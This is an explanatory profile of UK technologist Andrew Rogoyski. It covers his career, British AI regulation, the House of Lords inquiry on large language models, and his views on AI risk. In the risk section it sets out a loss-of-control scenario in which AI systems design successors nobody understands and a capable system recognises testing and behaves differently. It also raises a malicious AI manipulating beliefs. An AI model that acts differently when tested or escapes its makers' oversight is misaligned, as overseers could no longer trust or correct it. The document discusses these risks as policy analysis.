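# Andrew Rogoyski on UK AI regulation, large language models and AI risk

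## Who is Andrew Rogoyski, and what experience does he bring to AI?

Andrew Rogoyski is a British technologist who connects the University of Surrey's artificial intelligence (AI) institute with companies, government and other outside bodies. He trained as a physicist, spent about 30 years in the technology industry and worked on cyber security in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government. British media often ask him to comment on AI. The University of Surrey's *People* page gives his current title as Director of Partnerships and Innovation of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, though some profiles, including Future Towns Innovation Hub's *Andrew Rogoyski*, call him "Innovation Director".

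Rogoyski gives the fullest account of his career in Archives of IT's *Andrew Rogoyski* (2023), the transcript of an oral history interview of 30 March 2023. The interview took place four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and in the same week that the government published its AI White Paper on regulation, which he criticised. Other records mostly support his account of his career, with some differences over dates and credit.

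### From plasma physics to industry

Rogoyski has a first degree in astrophysics and a PhD from King's College London. For the PhD, he fired a high-energy laser at materials to turn them into plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, and used the soft X-rays it gave off for microscopy and for printing the patterns on computer chips. Researchers who wanted such X-rays at the time had to use a synchrotron, a particle accelerator on the scale of a national facility, and he was trying to build a source that would fit in a laboratory. He ran the experiments from a BBC Micro, a 1980s home computer, and simulated plasmas on a Cray supercomputer at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, where he later worked on X-ray lasers and nuclear fusion.

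Rogoyski joined Logica, a British software company, in 1990 and stayed for about eleven years. He led work on signal and image processing, ran a unit called Surveillance Systems and finished with a year in retail banking. He told Archives of IT that he left because he could see how technology in defence and space helped people or kept them safe, but could not see this in finance. He then spent three years at ESYS, a small space consultancy in Guildford, and two as managing director of the space division of QinetiQ, a company the government had formed from part of its defence laboratories. After that he spent four years at Charteris, a technology consultancy.

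Charteris also advised on large computing contracts that had gone wrong, and Rogoyski became convinced that they fail because the customer's written requirements are mistaken, which both sides discover only after the supplier has spent years and millions of pounds building the system. He thought the public sector was more prone to this because its spending rules and heavy contracts make it hard to change plans. He favoured building early prototypes, showing them to users and discarding what did not work, a method he had first tried on an AI project at Logica.

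Rogoyski's later jobs also involved AI. His biography at Polytechnique Insights briefly mentions early AI techniques for satellite images at QinetiQ, threat detection at the IT company CGI and AI-based products at Roke Manor Research, an electronics engineering firm. He has described only the Logica project in detail.

### The sonar expert system and the black box problem

Much of Rogoyski's early work at Logica was contract research for government defence laboratories on passive sonar, which detects ships and submarines by the sound they make, without sending out a signal. He still cannot discuss some of it. One project was an expert system, an older kind of AI that applies rules taken from human experts and can show the steps of its reasoning.

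The team began by interviewing sonar experts at length about how they interpreted what they heard. It then encoded that knowledge in a "knowledge base" that a computer could use, and wrote a program in Lisp, then a common language for AI, to apply it automatically. For example, a rule in such a system might be to consider a certain class of engine if the sound contains a steady tone at a particular frequency and fainter tones at multiples of it. The program chained such rules together until it reached a conclusion.

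Operators could check the result because the program also produced a written account of how it had reached it and what had triggered each step. The account listed the rules the program had actually applied, so no one had to reconstruct its reasoning afterwards. Such a list does not prove that the rules are right, but an expert who disagrees with the conclusion can find the rule responsible and change it.

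According to Rogoyski, nearly all the expert systems of the period failed because they were so hard to keep up to date. Human experts keep learning, and new things appear in the world they study. Each change required more interviews and more hand-written corrections, which took a great deal of expert time. Because people had written everything in the knowledge base, they could read all of it, but they also had to update it themselves.

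A neural network avoids that labour because nobody has to write its rules. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number, or weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the network gives good answers. The networks that Rogoyski's colleagues tried at Logica had two or three hidden layers and a few dozen units, and still took hours or days to train. Modern ones have billions of weights. What such a network has learned is spread across all of its weights in a form that people cannot read. This creates the black box problem, in which engineers know what went in and what came out but cannot say how one led to the other. Rogoyski compared it to the brain, where knowing what a single neuron is doing would not reveal what the person is thinking.

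He gave two examples of why this matters: a system that decides whether someone gets a mortgage and one that drives a car. An expert system that refused a mortgage could print the rule that the applicant had failed, and the lender could defend the rule or drop it. A neural network calculates its refusal from all its weights together. If the lender suspects a mistake, there is no single line to correct, and retraining the network on new examples may also change its answers for other applicants. With the car, investigators may have the camera images and the command sent to the brakes, but still not know why those images led to that command. In 2023, Rogoyski judged that explaining and correcting such failures is never straightforward and often impossible. He later cited the same problem when he called for people at AI companies to answer for mistakes.

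The public encounters the problem mainly through large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, such as those behind ChatGPT. Rogoyski dated the revival of neural networks to 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton showed how well they could recognise images. He traced the language models to the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The training text comes from books and the internet, so the models absorb the prejudices of the people who wrote it, and developers then try to suppress the worst of those prejudices. He also reminded his interviewer that language models are only a small part of AI and that the older methods are still used.

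He was less careful with one set of figures. Citing OpenAI, he said that the computing needed for a large AI model had doubled every three and a half months for ten years, and had grown by a factor of 300,000. Either figure implies enormous growth, but the two are inconsistent. A factor of 300,000 is about 18 doublings, which would take a little over five years at that pace, while ten years would give a factor of about 20 billion.

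Rogoyski has also seen enthusiasm for AI collapse. During such a period, which researchers call an AI winter, funding stops, companies fold and universities close departments. One followed the Lighthill report of the early 1970s, which was sceptical about the field's prospects in Britain. Expert systems led the recovery of the 1980s, and their failure brought on what Rogoyski calls his first AI winter. According to a short profile of him on Archives of IT's *Professor Nigel Gilbert CBE* page, he has lived through several. In the interview he described only that one at first hand, though he noted that researchers had dropped neural networks for at least ten years before 2012.

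### Cyber security and the limits of export control

Rogoyski came to cyber security policy through consulting. At Charteris he ran the government business, whose clients included the Home Office and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. By 2011 he was a partner at another consultancy, Defence Strategy and Solutions, and chaired the cyber group of Intellect, a technology trade association, according to Shephard Media's *Defence IT 2011*. After the consultancy lost its main client and closed, he moved to Roke Manor Research, which seconded him to the Office of Cyber Security and Information Assurance, the Cabinet Office team that coordinated a four-year, £650 million national cyber security programme.

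Rogoyski remembered the secondment as lasting two years. Civil Service World's *On the outside you think government is slow* (2015), written much closer to the time, gives it one year, after which CGI hired him as a vice president for cyber security. In that article he said that civil servants overestimated their influence over technology companies because they saw things from a British point of view, while the companies operated worldwide and had to balance the demands of many governments. He had to explain this to them "quite brutally". He in turn learned that ministers and officials get most things done by persuading people rather than giving orders, and he became slower to blame government for delay.

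His main work there was a plan to export British cyber security. The UK Government's *Cyber Security* (April 2013) valued these exports at £805 million in 2011 and set out how officials would help companies increase them, starting with the Gulf states, Brazil, India and Malaysia. The law firm Hunton's *UKTI publishes paper on UK governments approach to cybersecurity export market* describes it as the first export strategy paper of its kind. Rogoyski says he wrote it. The document names no author, but a footnote credits "Andrew Rogoyski of Roke Manor Research" with its model of the market, which he had developed from a US defence department scheme.

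That model lists surveillance, information operations and the analysis of social media to build "digital profiles" among the goods for sale, and elsewhere the strategy counts government intelligence-gathering systems as an export opportunity. The strategy also tells companies not to export where there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the product to violate human rights, and concedes that traditional defence export controls do not always readily apply to cyber security. Ten years later Rogoyski described the same difficulty to Archives of IT. He said officials who were used to military equipment crossing a border in a box now had to control software that anyone could send anywhere instantly. Some of that software, such as tools for profiling social media users, had a purely commercial purpose until a repressive state acquired it.

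He says he helped draft the first export controls on cyber tools. The UK Government's report on strategic export controls for 2013 does not name him, but it describes what are very probably the rules he meant. In December 2013, the 41 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and on goods with both civil and military uses, accepted a British proposal on cyber technologies after almost 18 months of negotiation. The new controls covered equipment and software for creating and delivering "intrusion software", which breaks into devices, and tools for extracting messages and the data about them.

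Many other products stayed outside the licensing system. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) acknowledged the gap. FCO's *Cyber Export Guidance* describes how the office worked with the technology trade association techUK and a human rights institute on a 35-page guide, published in November 2014, to help companies judge the risks of a sale themselves.

The controls had a mixed record. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, describes how the European Union adopted them fairly quickly while the United States struggled to. When American officials proposed their version in 2015, companies and security researchers objected that the wording would also cover the tools defenders use to test their own networks and report flaws. The government withdrew the proposal, negotiated exemptions in 2016 and 2017, and brought the amended controls into force in 2021.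 The arrangement could not bind states outside it, such as Israel and China, and a company could escape a licensing rule by moving its office. In Europe, where the rules applied, investigators reported in 2021 that several governments had used Pegasus spyware without triggering export controls.

As Korzak points out, the 2013 rules set a precedent by bringing human rights into the Wassenaar system. But agreement took almost 18 months, the United States did not apply the rules until eight years after that, and officials struggled to write a definition that covered harmful tools without also covering useful ones. Anyone drafting controls on trained AI models faces much the same problem, because a model is also software that a company can copy or serve across a border.

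### The Surrey institute

After CGI, Rogoyski returned to Roke as innovation director, and in 2020 he moved to the University of Surrey. He told Surrey Research Park's *Forging links between business and academia* that he wanted to "find a way to give back". His first post there covered industry partnerships in AI, mobile networks and cyber security. The university's *Surrey Institute for People-Centred Artificial Intelligence (PAI)* dates the AI institute's launch to November 2021.

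The institute brings together engineers and computer scientists, many of them from a long-established centre for computer vision and speech, with specialists in health, law, business and the social sciences from across the university. It builds on an existing network of about 300 researchers. The institute calls its approach "people-centred". According to University of Surrey's *Vision and challenges*, the starting point for AI "should be people rather than technology", so researchers should begin with what individuals and society need and design the system to suit. Adrian Hilton, the founding director, says in University of Surrey's *make AI part of the answer* that the field has spent years learning how to build AI and should now let the human perspective lead.

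This principle is broad, and few developers would say they oppose it. Rogoyski made it more concrete in the 2023 interview, when he spoke of designing AI from the start for people designers tend to overlook, including neurodivergent people and those with accessibility needs. He handles the business side, building relationships with outside organisations, managing intellectual property and helping new companies get started, while Hilton and three academic co-directors lead the research.

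### What kind of expert he is

Rogoyski's publication record fits that division of labour. His University of Surrey staff profile, *Andrew Rogoyski*, lists 21 papers and reports from 1986 to 2006. Eleven concern lasers, plasmas and X-rays. Eight from his years at Logica deal with sonar, infrared images and target recognition, which is close to what people now call machine perception. The last two are about aircraft communications and a space instrument. The profile also lists one recent work on AI, a report on how Thailand might adopt it, which covers regulation, standards, data sharing and skills.

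None of these is a study of the safety of modern AI models, such as how to test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Rogoyski speaks on such questions as a well-informed engineer who follows other people's research. He has more direct authority on how organisations buy and build complex systems, why some kinds of software are hard to explain, and what happens when a government tries to control a technology that global companies own.

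Much of his public comment is brief and tied to the news. In May 2025, for example, the University of Surrey published his commentary on AI Mode, a new form of Google search. His post depends on good relations with companies, and his profile lists advisory roles with techUK and the banking group NatWest. These ties give him an insider's view of the industry he comments on. They may also give him reasons to be tactful, though he has been openly critical of the largest AI companies.

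## How does he think Britain should regulate AI, and what did his institute tell the Lords?

In his March 2023 interview, one day after the government published its AI White Paper, Rogoyski said Britain needed much firmer rules for AI than the government was proposing. His institute raised similar concerns with a House of Lords inquiry later that year. The Lords committee supported the government's basic plan but agreed that it was moving too slowly.

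### The government's plan

The government asked the bodies that already oversee medicines, banks, broadcasting and other fields to deal with AI in their own areas, rather than pass a single AI law or create a new AI regulator. This is called sector-based regulation. Britain has about 90 such regulators. They were to follow five principles, which the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) lists as safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The last means that people should be able to challenge a decision and have a wrong one put right.

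These principles had no legal force, though the government expected to give regulators a duty to take account of them later. It also promised "central functions", teams of officials who would look out for new risks, assess those that crossed sectors and help 90 regulators apply the principles in roughly the same way. The teams would also support companies testing new products and try to keep British rules compatible with those of other countries.

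Business groups broadly welcomed the flexibility. Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, told the committee that he had no "philosophical objection" to legislation and expected "binding requirements" at some point, but said that working without a statute let the government react faster. The committee gave examples of regulating too early and of regulating too late. The Red Flag Act of 1865 made someone walk in front of every motor car with a flag, which soon looked absurd. Seat belts date from 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear them until 1983.

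### Rogoyski's objections

Rogoyski agreed with his interviewer's suggestion that Britain was starting a "run to the bottom" with softer rules than Europe's, and that this was very dangerous. He told Archives of IT that the White Paper had surprised him because he had believed officials were thinking seriously about the subject.

Rogoyski first complained that the government was "kicking the can down the road". He said it had told the regulators that AI was their problem and might make them deal with it in a couple of years.

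He also objected to regulating AI by sector. The same AI system can be used in healthcare, finance and many other fields, and he called it "a nonsense" to have different regulatory regimes for one technology. He said the EU had considered a more federated approach while preparing its AI Act but rejected it, partly because it seemed impractical.

Rogoyski said Britain was out of step with the EU, the US and even China, all of which had stronger controls or were developing them. He wanted "guiderails" for industry and a role for academics as advisers, so that the pursuit of profit did not lead to AI disasters. He also wanted identifiable people to answer for negligence and shortcuts, which he expected to make companies more careful.

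Rogoyski did not say what he would replace the White Paper with. He called for neither a single AI regulator nor a particular law, and his argument does not settle what he would prefer, because a country can have common rules without a single body to enforce them. The EU took roughly this approach in its AI Act, which sets rules for the whole market but leaves much of the enforcement in banking and medical devices to the authorities that already supervise those fields.

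### One model in a hospital and a bank

Suppose a hospital uses a large language model to summarise patients' records and suggest diagnoses, and a bank uses the same model to summarise mortgage applications and draft letters explaining its decisions. Under the White Paper, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) would look at the hospital's system as a medical device, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would supervise the bank. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, would have an interest in both.

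The government's approach works well for risks that depend on how people use the model. A patient can die if a model misses a symptom, and a family can lose a house if it misreads a payslip. The MHRA already knows what clinical evidence to ask for and the FCA knows how a bank should treat its customers, whereas a new AI regulator would have to learn both jobs. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who now speaks for the government on AI, relied on this point in a written answer of February 2026, saying that AI had so many applications that the vast majority of systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Lord Harper, a member of the government that produced the White Paper, added in a Lords debate that June that existing regulators can balance AI principles against their duties to support growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

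Rogoyski's objection is stronger when the fault is in the model itself. If the developer issues an update that makes the model more likely to invent facts, the hospital's summaries could include allergies that patients do not have, and the bank's could include debts that applicants never took on. Each regulator would see only the errors in its own sector. They may run separate tests, reach different conclusions and give the developer conflicting instructions. Each can restrict what happens in its own sector, but is not well placed to make an overseas company repair a model that thousands of other organisations also use.

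The regulators also had very different resources. When the Lords committee asked about staffing, the FCA had more than 75 data scientists. The MHRA, which would have regulated the more dangerous use in this example, had two data scientists and the equivalent of one and a half AI governance specialists, though it planned to hire more. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which might have to investigate discrimination by either the hospital or the bank, had no data scientists or AI governance specialists and little money to recruit any.

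Rogoyski therefore went too far in calling different regimes a nonsense. The hospital and the bank need some different rules. A single investigation of the model they both use would be enough, but the White Paper made nobody clearly responsible for carrying it out. Owen Larter of Microsoft suggested to the committee that each layer of the technology should have its own requirements. The developer could then be responsible for the model, and the hospital and the bank for how they used it.

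### What the institute told the Lords

The Lords inquiry looked at how large language models were likely to develop over three years and what Britain should do about it. Other organisations quoted some of its questions in their replies. *Capabilities and Trends of Large Language Models*, which Nyamande (2023) wrote for the computing profession's body BCS, answers a question about how the models would develop and how to improve confidence in forecasts. Carnegie UK (2023) concentrates on the question of how adequately the White Paper dealt with large language models and whether they needed a tailored approach.

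The committee accepted written evidence until 5 September 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, and received more than 900 pages. It also heard from 41 expert witnesses. The Surrey institute contributed only in writing, as submission LLM0060. The witness list credits the institute, not Rogoyski, so the submission's arguments are not necessarily his.

The Lords committee cited the submission in at least four footnotes:

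- **The White Paper and regulators' capacity.** The committee named the institute, the National Union of Journalists and the Glenlead Centre as critics who thought the plan expected too much of regulators and deferred decisions on regulation. Rogoyski had made the second complaint in his interview.
- **Skills.** The committee cited the institute, along with two witnesses who appeared in person, when it warned that the government would struggle to recruit AI specialists if the best academics and entrepreneurs took better offers overseas.
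- **Risk.** The institute was the only source for the point that models can misinform people unintentionally because they "hallucinate", or produce plausible statements that are false.
- **Jobs.** The committee listed the institute among its sources when it found no plausible evidence of imminent mass unemployment.

These citations show what the committee found useful, which may be only a small part of what the institute wrote. Three of the four footnotes also cite other sources, without specifying which source made which point. None of the footnotes concerns open models, which outsiders can download and adapt, or the rules in other countries, so they don't show the institute's views on either.

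### What the committee concluded

The committee published its report on 2 February 2024. It did not share Rogoyski's objection to sector-based regulation. It thought extensive legislation aimed only at large language models would be premature, because the technology was too new and bad rules might stifle innovation. A broader AI law was outside the scope of its inquiry.

Its witnesses had disagreed about when to legislate. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, wanted to start early and said developers should not have a "free pass". She pointed to medicine and aviation as evidence that governments can regulate complicated technology. Rachel Coldicutt of the research organisation Careful Industries said that rushed rules may be poor and discourage useful work, but that if Parliament waits for the harm to appear, it may spend years trying to undo established business models.

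The committee was much closer to Rogoyski's view on the government's slow progress. Eight months after the White Paper, Ofcom's director of strategy still did not know what "shape" the promised central teams would take. Stephen Almond of the Information Commissioner's Office said regulators were "keen to see progress".

The committee asked the government to staff those teams faster, write cross-sector guidelines and give some regulators power to investigate and penalise companies. Shared guidelines would make it less likely that the hospital and the bank received contradictory advice. The committee also wanted a legal review of liability, which could clarify whether the hospital, the bank or the developer should pay when the model causes harm. This was close to Rogoyski's concern about accountability, though he had spoken of holding individuals responsible as well as organisations.

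The committee wanted compulsory safety tests for the most powerful and risky models, and called it naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. Its immediate priority was to develop accredited standards and common auditing methods, so that a regulator could use them to check a company's claims.

The committee also worried about officials knowing too little about AI and depending on the companies for advice. It recommended more outside challenge to policy and more secondments from universities, industry and civil society. Rogoyski had also asked for academic advisers, which could benefit his own institute, an obvious candidate for the work.

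The committee also criticised the government's priorities. During 2023 ministers had disbanded the AI Council, a body of expert advisers, and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. They had also created the AI Safety Institute to examine advanced models, with about £400 million to spend by the end of the decade, and hosted the Bletchley summit on AI safety. The committee thought these decisions had focused policy too much on a narrow set of extreme dangers. It wanted more attention to everyday harms and to helping British organisations benefit from AI.

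The government kept its non-statutory approach when it replied to the White Paper consultation that February. PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* quotes critics within the technology industry who wanted urgent legislation.

### Labour's promised law

Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records the Lords' debate on the committee's report that November, in which a minister said the law would apply to a small number of developers and focus on future systems. Existing regulators would remain responsible for their sectors.

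This would have met part of Rogoyski's objection. The developer of the model used in the hospital and the bank might have faced one set of national rules, if the model was powerful enough to qualify. But the two sector regulators could still have made different demands of the people using it.

According to *AI regulation in the UK*, a note by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the government had not tabled the bill or disclosed any details, and seemed firmly opposed to a comprehensive AI law. The firm expected, at most, narrower measures on subjects such as copyright in late 2026. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that regulators still lacked money and powers, and that education regulators had no explicit remit over technology in schools. The witness also contrasted the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, its 2025 programme for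 spreading the use of AI, with how little it was doing about the risks.

Ministers replied that the existing system was getting stronger. In January 2026 Narayan said in another answer on Parallel Parliament that regulators were already collaborating extensively. In May an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) were enough. In a reply in Westminster Brief, the minister cited the rules that already apply at the point of use and new powers over unregulated chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

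Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has campaigned for a broader law since introducing his own AI bill in 2023. His *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) calls the government's approach "wait and see" and asks for a law based on principles that would apply across sectors. In a June 2026 debate, he was still pressing the government for its assessment of the case for such a law (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argues that a Labour government under Andy Burnham should carry out the narrower manifesto promise because models are now capable enough to justify it.

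Rogoyski expected regulators to wait a couple of years for a legal duty, if it came at all. More than three years later, ministers were still defending a system that relied on existing powers, plus a new one for chatbots.

### Losing access to American models

In August 2026 Rogoyski and Alan Woodward, a cyber security professor at Surrey, published a paper on a different weakness in British policy, the country's dependence on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises their argument.

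In June the US Department of Commerce had required Anthropic, an American developer, to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Users in Britain and other allied countries lost access without warning until the US government lifted the controls on 1 July. Legal commentators said it was the first time export controls had restricted a live AI service. Rogoyski had helped Britain apply such controls to cyber tools a decade earlier.

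He and Woodward think it is nearly impossible for Britain to compete directly with American and Chinese developers. They recommend running frontier models locally, where a foreign government cannot simply turn them off. They also say Britain should negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts, and include the risk of losing access in national risk registers and in its terms for buying technology. They want Britain to spend what a medium-sized country can afford on AI, particularly on training people, and to keep paying for basic cyber security.

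The Lords committee had reached a similar view in 2024. It thought the government was badly suited to building its own language model and that buying a ready-made one was too risky. It suggested the government look into commissioning a model and running it on its own secure computers. Neither proposal removes the dependence entirely. An American developer would have to agree to hand over a copy, and the US government might object. Britain could keep using that copy in a dispute, but it could lose access to newer versions.

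Rogoyski and Woodward also see a difficulty with using open models as a backup. The United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models. If it asked its allies to do the same, one government would control both Britain's main supply and its backup.

Rogoyski and Woodward's case for basic security is more immediate. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, within eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half the steps. Each attempt cost about £65. The real attacks that Rogoyski and Woodward reviewed exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. They concluded that spending money on fixing these weaknesses in critical infrastructure now buys more protection than spending the same amount on training an advanced model.

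None of the five recommendations deals with sector regulators or Labour's promised bill. The 2023 interview remains his clearest statement on how Britain should regulate AI at home.

### Is Britain still out of step?

Rogoyski's comparison with the United States was the weakest of the three even in 2023. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University told the Lords committee that he expected Washington to move beyond voluntary commitments by giving existing regulators more authority, which is close to what the White Paper proposed. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results in October 2023, but President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. The United States still has no general AI law like the EU's. But the events of June 2026 showed that it is willing to use its existing powers against particular models, and Britain has done nothing comparable.

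China was a better example. Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said the country had put regulation into "overdrive", first with quick measures on matters such as watermarks and the accuracy of models' output, then with stricter rules. But these rules also serve the Communist Party's objectives, and their greater strength is not a reason for Britain to copy them.

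The contrast with the EU has grown since March 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. The Act came into force in August 2024, and duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Britain still divides the work among its sector regulators. *AI regulation in the UK*, a survey by the law firm Bird & Bird, presents this as a deliberate alternative to the EU's approach. The Lords committee also saw advantages in a separate approach, since Britain lacks the EU's large market and is less inclined to regulate.

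That path may give Britain less independence than it appears to. The Glenlead Centre warned the committee that without its own legislation Britain would become a "rule-taker", as companies followed stricter rules made elsewhere. A British company that sells an AI system in the EU already has to comply with the Act there. If it applies the same standards at home, its British customers benefit from rules Parliament had no part in writing, and otherwise they have to rely on whichever British regulator covers the product.

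## How dangerous does he think AI is, and does he trust the companies building it?

Rogoyski takes seriously the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. He has also warned about dangers that don't depend on such advances, including economic shocks, false information and companies that cut corners. In his 2023 interview with Archives of IT, he said he had tried to sign an open letter calling for a pause on the largest models, but the website had crashed because so many people were signing.

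### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), eight days before the interview. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance.

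Rogoyski remembered the request as a moratorium on GPT-5, but it applied to any laboratory and any system above the GPT-4 level. He was right that the signatories did not want to stop all AI research. As he understood it, they wanted developers to take "a cold hard look" at what they were about to do before going further. He found the form slightly intimidating because it asked for his accolades and gave a Nobel Prize as an example. He did not say whether he planned to try again.

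The letter had more than 1,800 signatures by the day after the interview and later passed 31,000. It also met immediate objections. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that four specialists whose work the letter cited expressed concern about it. Marc de Kamps, a computer scientist at the University of Leeds, later said a moratorium on risky AI would be impossible to enforce because nobody could draw a technical line between useful and risky systems. His comment appears in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, a set of comments gathered for journalists that November.

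The letter is open to that criticism because it includes no measure of how powerful a model is, and a laboratory may not find out until it has finished the training that the pause was meant to prevent. Regulators could use computing power as a rough substitute, and the signatories wanted governments to track large concentrations of it. But the laboratories never agreed to the pause, so nobody had to decide how to measure a model's power.

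### How people might lose control

Rogoyski's concern began with what language models could already do. He thought the larger ones were producing new things instead of rearranging their training data, such as a picture of a hamster in a pink party hat carrying a suitcase, which nobody was likely to have drawn before. He was more struck that they had captured the structure of human language, which scholars have struggled to describe for centuries. Developers were making each generation many times larger than the last, and he said nobody quite knew what the next one would do.

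His interviewer then asked whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might create itself, an idea he associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Rogoyski thought the most likely route was gradual. People would use AI systems to design more advanced ones, and use those to design the next, until their abilities were indistinguishable from human intelligence. He compared this to the computer in Douglas Adams's novels that designs its own successor. At some point the machines would become too complex for people to understand, or "black boxes writ large".

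Suppose engineers use a model to design its replacement and can follow most of its design choices. The replacement works better, but the designs it produces for the next model are harder to follow. The engineers use them anyway, because they perform well in tests and a competitor is doing the same. After several rounds, nobody can explain how the latest system reaches its answers or why it was designed that way. If it then starts to do something harmful, its makers may not notice in time or know what to change.

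The last step is the weakest, because people can control things they do not fully understand. Doctors used anaesthetics safely for generations without knowing exactly how they worked, because they had tested them on many patients. But a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike a drug, might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Testing is therefore less reassuring if the system's aims may differ from those of its makers.

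In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, responding to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech in October 2023, Rogoyski said powerful AI had to be aligned with human interests and that "nobody knows how to do that yet". Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI, was more optimistic. He said his company had made substantial progress in getting AI to follow human intentions in unfamiliar situations, though that is some way short of a general solution.

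Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath disputed the premise, saying his research showed that language models had no emergent reasoning abilities, meaning ones that appear without anyone training for them. He attributed their apparent reasoning to memory, skill with language and an ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. He concluded that developers could release the models without worrying about hidden dangerous abilities, and that making them larger was unlikely to change this. The simulated cyber attacks in Rogoyski and Woodward's paper have since undermined that conclusion.

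When Rogoyski discussed the pause letter, he attributed the warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and loss of control to "some". He acknowledged much debate about how realistic they were, but thought people should treat them very seriously. He did not give a probability of disaster or a date for superintelligence. He did not know whether people would recognise such an intelligence or whether it would think as they do, and said nobody could yet predict this. He mentioned that some science fiction writers see AI as the natural successor to any intelligent species, but did not say that he agreed.

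### Where he and the Lords committee differ

The Lords committee took a calmer view in its February 2024 report. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in financial damage, and an existential risk as a global threat to human life. It thought a catastrophe was unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out. It called concerns about existential risk exaggerated and thought such an outcome very unlikely even within ten years.

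These forecasts do not contradict Rogoyski, because he gave no timetable. Someone could accept them all and still believe that AI systems will eventually design successors that people cannot control. The three years end in early 2027, and Britain has not yet had an AI disaster on the committee's scale. This supports the committee's short-term judgement but does not test Rogoyski's longer-term argument.

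Neither Rogoyski nor the committee was content to leave safety to the companies. Rogoyski was willing to support a pause on the largest models while people considered the danger, but the committee wanted development to continue, with compulsory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. The committee also worried that extreme scenarios were taking up too much of the government's attention, whereas Rogoyski worried that people would not take them seriously enough.

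### Dangers that need no superintelligence

Two months after the interview, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that the world should make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority. Many leading researchers and company heads signed it. Rogoyski said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that the threat "could be real" but might not take the form people expected.

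His "abiding concern" was that companies would adopt AI faster than society could adjust, causing an economic shock like those from COVID and the war in Ukraine. He also feared that false information could overwhelm people. He said social media had already shown how much harm people could do to each other, and that a malicious AI might manipulate what they believed. Such an AI could wreck a fragile economy much more easily than start a war between humans and robots.

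The committee's definition of a catastrophe does not cover all of this. An economic shock on the scale of COVID would cause far more than tens of billions in damage, but it might not directly kill 1,000 people. So Rogoyski could be right about a very serious danger without the committee being wrong about catastrophic risk.

He did not want to stop AI development altogether, and listed its benefits in drug discovery, fraud detection, medical diagnosis and battery design. He thought it might take an "AI Incident" to get governments to negotiate. He considered regulation difficult because the technology moved quickly, the winner might take the whole market, and any controls had to work worldwide without destroying the benefits.

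Rogoyski has not been consistent about where the danger comes from. In May 2023 he described a malicious AI that might deceive people or attack an economy. In October, discussing criminals, terrorists and hostile states, he said "the problem isn't AI, it's bad people", but in the same comment he said nobody knew how to align powerful AI. Misuse and misalignment can both be real dangers, but they need different safeguards. Developers can try to use filters to stop a terrorist from getting weapons information from a model, though Rogoyski pointed out that these are hard to build and that someone has to decide what to withhold. Such filters would do little about a model that pursues the wrong goal by itself.

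### Do such warnings distract from present harms?

Several of the experts who commented alongside him in May 2023 thought the extinction statement was a mistake. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, said there was no evidence of an existential threat but plenty that AI systems used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance were inaccurate and prejudiced. He said searching for risks that might never exist drew attention away from these problems. Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath wanted the signatories to explain how AI could kill eight billion people, since unemployment, misinformation and discrimination would not.

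Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, made the most serious criticism. She argued that talk of superintelligence helps the companies that promote it by presenting AI itself as the danger and diverting attention from the people who design and sell it. Governments were drafting their first AI rules, and she feared they would write them for imaginary systems and leave today's companies unaccountable.

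Civil society groups made a similar complaint during the government's AI summit that November. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) called on governments to prioritise harms already affecting people's rights and daily lives, and not to focus narrowly on frontier models.

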